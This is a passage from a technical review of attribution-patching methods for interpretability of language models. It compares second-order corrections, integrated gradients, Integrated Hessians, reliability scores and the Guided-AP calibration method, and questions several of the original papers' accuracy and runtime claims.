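| Pre-activation neurons | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Pre-activation neurons | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pre-activation neurons | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Post-activation neurons | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Post-activation neurons | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

For MLP neurons, using post-activation values reduces the error much more than adding a second-order term to the pre-activation estimate, and it doesn't need a second backward pass. In Pythia-410M, the error is 4.3% for the post-activation estimate without the second-order term and 11.7% for the pre-activation estimate with it.

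The second-order correction hardly changes the post-activation error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the network being nearly linear after the neuron's activation function. That explains why the error is small, but not why the correction removes so little of it. If quadratic curvature in the rest of the network caused the error, the correction should remove most of it. The cause may be higher-order terms, or rounding error in the exact patches, since a single neuron's effect is usually tiny.

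The correction barely changes overall rankings, moving Kendall's τ by between −0.001 and +0.015, but it can improve the top of the ranking. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, the estimated top five heads include 70% of the true top five with first-order estimates, 73% with one correction and 83% with five corrections.

### Integrated gradients at the same cost

Zhang and Wang compare five correction steps with integrated gradients using ten gradients, since both take ten backward passes per component. They tested nine combinations of model and task. Seven were statistical ties, and the five-step correction won the other two:

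- **GPT-2 Small, indirect object:** 2.97% against 3.30% (p < 0.001).
- **Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object:** 2.94% against 3.16% (p = 0.041).

Both wins are very small. A one-sided p-value of 0.041 from one of nine comparisons is also weak evidence, so only the GPT-2 result is convincing.

One of the ties is Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, where the errors are 23.3% and 33.0% but the difference varies so much between prompts that it isn't significant (p = 0.18). Two accurate approximations of the same integral shouldn't differ by nearly ten percentage points, so at least one of them probably hasn't converged on some prompts.

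Zhang and Wang claim a larger advantage on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, where the five-step correction has an error of 18.0% and integrated gradients with 35 gradients has 18.5%. They conclude that the correction is more accurate with less than a third of the compute. But integrated gradients with ten gradients has an error of 17.3%, lower than both. The correction has an advantage only because the error of integrated gradients grows as the number of gradients increases.

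### Why Integrated Hessians corrects too little

Integrated Hessians is another method that uses second derivatives. Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee designed it in 2021 to measure interactions between a model's inputs, by applying integrated gradients to the output of integrated gradients. This produces a double average over points a + αβδ, where α and β both run from 0 to 1. The curvature part is

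∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·δᵀH(a + αβδ)δ dα dβ.

If the metric is quadratic, its Hessian is constant and the curvature part equals ¼δᵀHδ, because the average of αβ is ½ × ½ = ¼. The second-order Taylor term is ½δᵀHδ, so adding the curvature part to the first-order estimate removes only half of the error.

Zhang and Wang's results are consistent with this in GPT-2 Small, where Integrated Hessians reduces the error on the indirect-object task from 18.1% to 10.2%. In all nine comparisons, its error is 1.5 to 13.9 points higher than that of the five-step correction.

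However, the coefficient of ¼ covers only half of what Integrated Hessians computes. The full method also averages the gradient over the same points, which contributes another ¼δᵀHδ. When only one component changes, the two parts together give the exact effect on any smooth metric. Judging by their explanation, Zhang and Wang combined the curvature part with the gradient at the base value, which omits the second ¼δᵀHδ. Their comparison therefore shows a problem with this adaptation rather than with Integrated Hessians itself.

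### Why so much error remains

For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the error of integrated gradients keeps rising as more gradients are used, reaching 18.8% with about 40, although it should fall to zero. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction levels off at a similar error. If the correction's error above some fixed floor shrinks as 1/K², where K is the number of steps, the one-step and five-step figures imply a floor of about 17%.

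On factual completion in the same model, the five-step correction removes 4.2 of the 4.7 points that integrated gradients removes. That is about as much as a good Taylor correction could remove on this task, so most of the remaining error probably has another cause.

What else could cause it? There are several possibilities, and none fits all the results.

The exact patches may differ from the ones the estimates assume, for example by using a different corrupted prompt. A mismatch in the random replacement token would explain why the error is much larger on factual completion than on the indirect-object task, where the swapped name is fixed. But Greater-Than also uses a random token, and its error in Gemma-2-2B falls to 0.6%. The median error for Pythia-410M's heads on factual prompts also falls to 1.1% after one correction, which couldn't happen if every estimate were compared with the wrong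 patch. Any mismatch must mainly affect the most important heads, or affect only the top-5 error calculation.

If the calculation moved several heads at once, the scores would include interactions between heads, which computing more gradients can't remove. Zhang and Wang say they move one head at a time when computing integrated gradients, so this would happen only if their implementation had a mistake.

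**Abrupt changes.** A patch to an early head could suddenly switch a later head's attention from one token to another. If the switch happens between two sampled points, both methods can miss it and agree on the same wrong answer. This could affect only a few important heads, as any explanation of the results must. But going from 10 to 40 gradients should start to capture the switch and reduce the error, and the error grew instead.

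Zhang and Wang computed gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere. Rounding error matters most for components with tiny effects, so it is unlikely to explain errors of 60% in the components with the largest effects.

A simple check could separate these explanations. Computing each gradient requires a forward pass, which also gives the metric's value at that point, and one more forward pass gives its value at the end of the patch. If the total change in the metric differs from the recorded exact effect, the two calculations used different interventions. If they match, comparing the actual and estimated changes at each step would show where the gradient estimates are inaccurate.

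### One product for all components includes cross terms

Zhang and Wang argue that their correction scales better than integrated gradients because one Hessian-vector product covers all components at once. They read off each component's part of the product, but that part doesn't give the effect of patching the component alone.

To see why, join the activation differences of all n components into one long vector, v = (δ₁, …, δₙ). The joint Hessian has a block Hᵢⱼ for each pair of components. The part of the product Hv that belongs to component i is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, and its dot product with δᵢ is

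δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The second-order correction for component i should include only δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. The other second-order terms are interactions with components that stay at their base values when we patch i alone.

The metric in the "Nobel Peace" circuit is A × B. The first-order estimate of −1 for corrupting A alone is exact, so the correct second-order term is zero. But the cross term is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, and adding half of it changes the estimate to −½.

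Averaging gradients gives this same score when A and B move together, and the two methods give equal scores for every quadratic metric. The joint product is therefore useful for joint effects, but for single patches it has the problem that Zhang and Wang criticise in EAP-IG.

The cross terms can be much larger than the term the correction needs. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared cross terms by the size of the head's own term. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152. If the cross terms had random signs, their sum with all 1,152 heads would typically be about 77 times as large as the head's own term. The signs aren't random in a real patch, so the actual sum could be smaller or larger.

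One can filter out the cross terms by multiplying each activation difference by a random sign and averaging over many products, but they average out slowly. With a ratio of 77, it takes about 6,000 products just to reduce the typical noise to the size of the head's own term. Computing a separate product for each head takes only 1,152 products and has no such noise.

Zhang and Wang's accuracy results probably come from separate products. If cross terms are this large in the models they tested, joint products are unlikely to have reduced the median error in Gemma-2-2B to 0.8%. Their formal guarantee also uses only each component's own term. The low compute and the high accuracy therefore seem to come from two different calculations.

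### What this means for large models

Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because it would take 25 GPU-days per task, but they report five-step corrections for the same model. By their count, five steps take ten backward passes per component, enough to compute ten gradients for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients should therefore have been about as feasible if they corrected each head separately, but if they moved all the heads together, the scores include interactions between heads.

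Their reported runtimes also suggest separate products. One-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours in the experiments with the largest models. No task had more than 200 prompts, so the longest run took at least 500 seconds per prompt. For Pythia-2.8B, which is about a third the size of Llama-3.1-8B, they report 8.9 seconds per prompt for all components. The longer runtimes may also include the exact patches, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

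In circuit tests, the five-step correction, using a separate product for each connection, did better than EAP and EAP-IG on both MIB scores in five of six combinations of model and task. But the timing table lists 5.8 seconds for one-step correction of 32,491 connections on 100 examples in GPT-2 Small. Separate products would require computing about 560,000 products per second, so that figure must describe a joint calculation instead. The table also lists a shorter time for five steps (4.5 seconds) than for one, which is hard to explain.

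Separate Hessian-vector products are a poor substitute for exact patching because each one takes more compute than an exact patch. An exact patch needs a single forward pass, while the second backward pass of a Hessian-vector product goes back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per product and 0.009 seconds per exact patch, a ratio of about 15. They ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time, so better software could narrow the gap.

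They also timed the methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Each correction covered only 256 neurons. The table shows the results for the indirect-object task, with error as a share of the total size of the true effects.

| Method | Neurons corrected or patched per layer | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0 | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| One-step correction | 256 | 1.32% | 18.7 |
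| Five-step correction | 256 | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 256 | 1.31% | 147 |
| Exact patching | 14,336 | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The difference was larger on the other two tasks, where exact patching took 53 and 69 seconds and the five-step correction still took about 169.

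## Which estimates need checking, and can a few exact patches repair the rest?

Patching a single component exactly takes less compute than calculating a second-order correction for it, so exact patches are the obvious way to repair bad estimates. Deciding which components to patch is harder, because checking only the largest estimates misses components whose estimates are wrongly small.

### The reliability score

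Zhang and Wang try to find the bad estimates before any exact patching. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|).

A score of 0.1 means the second-order correction would change the estimate by 10%. Above 1, the correction is larger than the estimate and can reverse its sign.

If the metric is quadratic along the patch, R is exactly the error relative to the estimate. Otherwise the remainder Φ also matters. Dividing the cubic bound on Φ by the size of the second-order term gives

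α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|),

and if α is below 1, the relative error lies within the limits

(1 − α)R ≤ |E|/|∇M·δ| ≤ (1 + α)R.

With R = 0.2 and α = 0.5, for example, the error is between 10% and 30% of the estimate. The upper limit still holds for larger α, but the lower one eventually drops to zero or below, and a high score then no longer proves the estimate is wrong. In practice, α is unknown because it depends on L₃, the upper bound on how fast the curvature changes.

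A low score can also be misleading. Suppose we patch a GELU neuron's pre-activation z and the rest of the network is linear, so all the curvature comes from the neuron. GELU's second derivative is zero at z = −1.41, so if z starts there, the score is 0 however far the patch moves it. If the patch moves z to 2, the neuron's output rises by 2.07, but the first-order estimate is −0.44. The bound doesn't help here, since α is infinite when the curvature is zero.

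The score would have flagged the badly underrated head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, which scores 1.32. But the head's actual error was 3.4 times its estimate, so the score did not indicate how large the error was.

### How well does the score find bad estimates?

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate would have a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

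The recommended threshold of 0.3 flagged about 1,440 components, or 40% of the total. About 520 of those had bad estimates, a precision of 36%. It missed about 65 other components with bad estimates, so its recall was 89%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that the threshold leaves about 69% of the accurate estimates unflagged. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of that share and the recall, or 0.79 here. The full score could have a lower AUC than its own flag only if, among the flagged components, the accurate estimates tended to have higher scores. That would be strange, so the full score's AUC and the threshold results may come from different samples.

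When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters, first by the length of δ and then by the size of the true effect, the score's AUC was above 0.97 in all but the lowest quarter in every model they tested. The overall AUC can still be low if many of the bad estimates are in the lowest quarter, where effects are so small that a negligible error can exceed 50% of the effect. If the score did no better than chance there, more than half of the bad estimates would have to be in that quarter to bring the overall AUC down to 0.70.

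The score may therefore be good at finding the errors that matter. But sorting components by true effect requires patching them exactly, so only the division by length is usable in advance.

The share of flagged components also varies. In a separate test, the same threshold flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. A table of runtimes also gives 7% for the connections in GPT-2 Small. The mix of components could explain the gap between 40% and 7% in Pythia-410M. Estimates for pre-activation neurons are much less accurate than those for heads, so a much larger share of components would be flagged in a sample with many neurons. Recall and precision measured on one sample may therefore not hold for another.

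### Correcting only the flagged components

Zhang and Wang propose applying the second-order correction only where the score is high. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the compute. The top-5 error was about 12.2%, compared with 12.0% when every head was corrected. Correcting the same number of heads chosen at random did much worse.

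Median errors improve far less. With a threshold of 0.3, selective correction reduced the median error by 10.1% in Pythia-410M, 23.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30.1% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting everything reduced it by 72% to 90%. This is expected because components with errors of only a few percent usually have scores well below the threshold.

The 28% figure is misleading because it can't include the computation needed to score the heads. The score contains δᵀHδ, the only new quantity the correction needs, so anyone who has computed an exact score for every head can correct every head with almost no extra computation. The runtime estimate for GPT-2's connections also leaves out scoring. The 1.9 seconds given for selective correction is the 1.6 seconds for attribution patching plus 7% of the extra time for full correction.

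Selective correction could save compute if only the flagged heads received all five correction steps. Scoring a head takes two backward passes and all five steps take ten, so if 28% of heads need the other four steps, the average is about 4.2 passes per head. But patching the flagged heads exactly would take even less compute and leave no error in their estimates.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

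Kramár and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. Their diagnostic comes after the search and gives an upper limit on the effect of any component that the ranking missed. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the K components with the largest estimates (1,024 in their example).
2. Form a random subset of the others by including each one with probability p.
3. Patch the whole subset into the clean run at once and record the change in the metric.
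4. Repeat this many times. For each component, subtract the average change for subsets without it from the average change for subsets with it.
5. Find the smallest effect size θ for which a statistical test rejects, for every component, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.

The difference in step 4 estimates the component's own effect, because the other components' effects should average out. Each forward pass provides information about every component, so the method is practical for millions of neurons.

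The test in step 5 is a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. If the difference for one component is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, its effect is below about 0.043 at 99% confidence. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and lower the limit to about 0.032. The limit for the whole group is the highest limit among its components. This group limit needs no adjustment for the number of tests, because the conclusion requires every test to reject.

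The diagnostic assumes that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. In the earlier "Nobel Peace" example, if the circuit needs both A and B, corrupting A alone has an effect of −1, but the diagnostic estimates −1 + p. If either one is enough, the true effect is 0 and the estimate is −p. A small p reduces this bias but makes the estimates noisier, because each component appears in fewer subsets.

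The t-test also assumes that the averages are close to normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true when they inspected the data. They suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable.

In a test on a single prompt pair, the diagnostic's limit settled on the largest missed effect reasonably early. A set of many pairs had no large miss, and the limit kept falling as more subsets were added. The diagnostic takes relatively little compute for a set of prompts because each subset can use a different pair, whereas checking the top 1,024 components exactly takes 1,024 forward passes on every pair.

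A low limit for a set of prompts applies to the average effect across those prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one name, and averaging over many names makes these components look unimportant.

### Learning a correction from a small sample

The diagnostic uses exact patches to limit the error without reducing it. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses them to correct components that it never patches. For one layer of MLP neurons on one prompt, it has a budget of 256 exact patches:

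1. Run attribution patching to get an estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and take the median of their errors (true effect minus estimate).
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.

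This design patches some components exactly because a few carry most of the error, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. The errors of the rest tend to have the same sign on a given prompt, so one shift can improve many of their estimates. But in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

The median matters because the errors are uneven. Suppose five errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, a total of 0.58. Shifting the estimates by the median, 0.02, lowers the total absolute error to 0.50. Shifting them by the mean, 0.116, raises it to 0.77, because the one large error makes the shift too big for the other four. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

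The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues patched the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error of those 256, the results got worse in eight of nine combinations. On Gemma's indirect-object task, the error nearly doubled. Dividing the neurons into groups was unnecessary there, since a plain random sample did about as well.

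### Does it beat verifying the largest estimates?

The main comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same runtime to replace the largest estimates with exact patching results and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

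These gains are useful for getting accurate values across a whole layer, but they don't help much with finding the most important neurons. Both methods identified nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the improvement is mostly in the thousands of small effects.

The next table compares Guided-AP with other methods on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. The error is a share of the total size of the true effects, and times are in seconds per layer. The second-order methods and integrated gradients corrected the estimates for 256 neurons per layer.

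| Method | Factual: error | Factual: time | Agreement: error | Agreement: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 | 1.40% | 0.29 |
| Verifying the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 | 0.91% | 1.67 |
| AtP* with verification | 1.72% | 2.69 | 0.90% | 2.62 |
| One-step second-order correction | 1.76% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| Five-step second-order correction | 1.76% | 169 | 0.93% | 170 |
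| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.76% | 147 | 0.92% | 146 |
| Guided-AP | 1.23% | 1.30 | 0.72% | 1.64 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 53.4 | 0% | 69.2 |

The methods that use derivatives could hardly have done better in this test. Even correcting the estimates for 256 neurons perfectly would leave the other 14,080 unchanged. Verification, which removes the error for each neuron it patches, gets almost the same result in a fraction of the time. Guided-AP has a lower error because it is the only method in the table that uses exact patches to adjust the estimates for neurons it hasn't patched.

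Which method is cheaper depends on how much accuracy one needs. If the target is an average error of 2%, plain attribution patching already meets it on all three Gemma tasks. The results for a target of 1% are mixed:

- On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds per layer. Verification needed 2,416 exact patches and 16.4 seconds to reach 1%.
- On subject-verb agreement, verification needed only 32 patches and 0.43 seconds. Guided-AP took 1.25 seconds, though its error was lower, at 0.71%.
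- On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.20%. Verification needed 5,664 patches and 21.8 seconds.

Verification works well on subject-verb agreement because a few neurons with large estimates account for much of the error. On the other two tasks, the error is spread over many more neurons, and a shared shift can help more.

### Where might a shared error come from?

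Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. Normalization is one possible cause, since a small patch perpendicular to the residual stream shrinks the existing metric whichever way the patch points.

Rounding can also distort the exact effects. Each one subtracts the same base value of the metric, so a rounding error in that value shifts them all by the same amount. Guided-AP would then learn the rounding error along with the real approximation error.

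Zhang and colleagues checked for rounding error by recomputing the model's final step in 64-bit precision. When they compared the original estimates with the new exact effects, the gains on Gemma fell from 17%, 26% and 20% to 10%, 23% and 15%. When they also used the more precise values for the sample of 64 neurons, the gains returned to 16%, 25% and 20%. Rounding in the final step therefore explains little of the shared error, but the rest of the model still ran in 32-bit precision, so rounding in earlier layers could contribute.

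### Correcting averages over many prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over a set of prompts. Guided-AP has a version for this that relies on a component's errors being similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 32 exact patches on each of 50 calibration prompts, 1,600 in total, choosing the attention heads with the largest estimates. They averaged each head's measured errors and added the result to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. The new prompts required no exact patches, and heads without measurements kept their original estimates.

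The table shows how the error of the averages changed compared with plain attribution patching.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object | +5% | +52% |

The factual results are impressive, especially since the exact patches covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. The improvements on subject-verb agreement are not statistically established, and the correction clearly worsened results on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

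Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in that case. The method measures a head only on prompts where its estimate is among the largest, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. For example, a head's estimate is more likely to be among the largest on prompts where it is too high. A correction based on the measured errors would then lower the estimate on every prompt, including those where it was accurate or too low. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but would use more patches on unimportant heads.

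They also tried using the calibration prompts to predict which heads most need exact patches on new prompts. With 16 patches per prompt and compute projected to 10,000 prompts, this lowered the error by 12% on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, compared with checking the largest estimates using the same total compute. But it raised the error by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 18% to 20% on factual completion in both models. On factual completion, the largest estimates already include most of the largest errors, so a learned choice has little room to improve on them.

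Calibration also saves compute only when it is used on enough prompts. Where correcting the averages helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it takes less total compute than verification after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection needs 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to reach that point at the smallest budget. These figures are projected from measured compute, since the evaluation used 100 prompts per task. Most of the experiments on attribution-patching error described so far used fewer than 300 prompts, and at that size verifying the largest estimates is the better use of the same compute.
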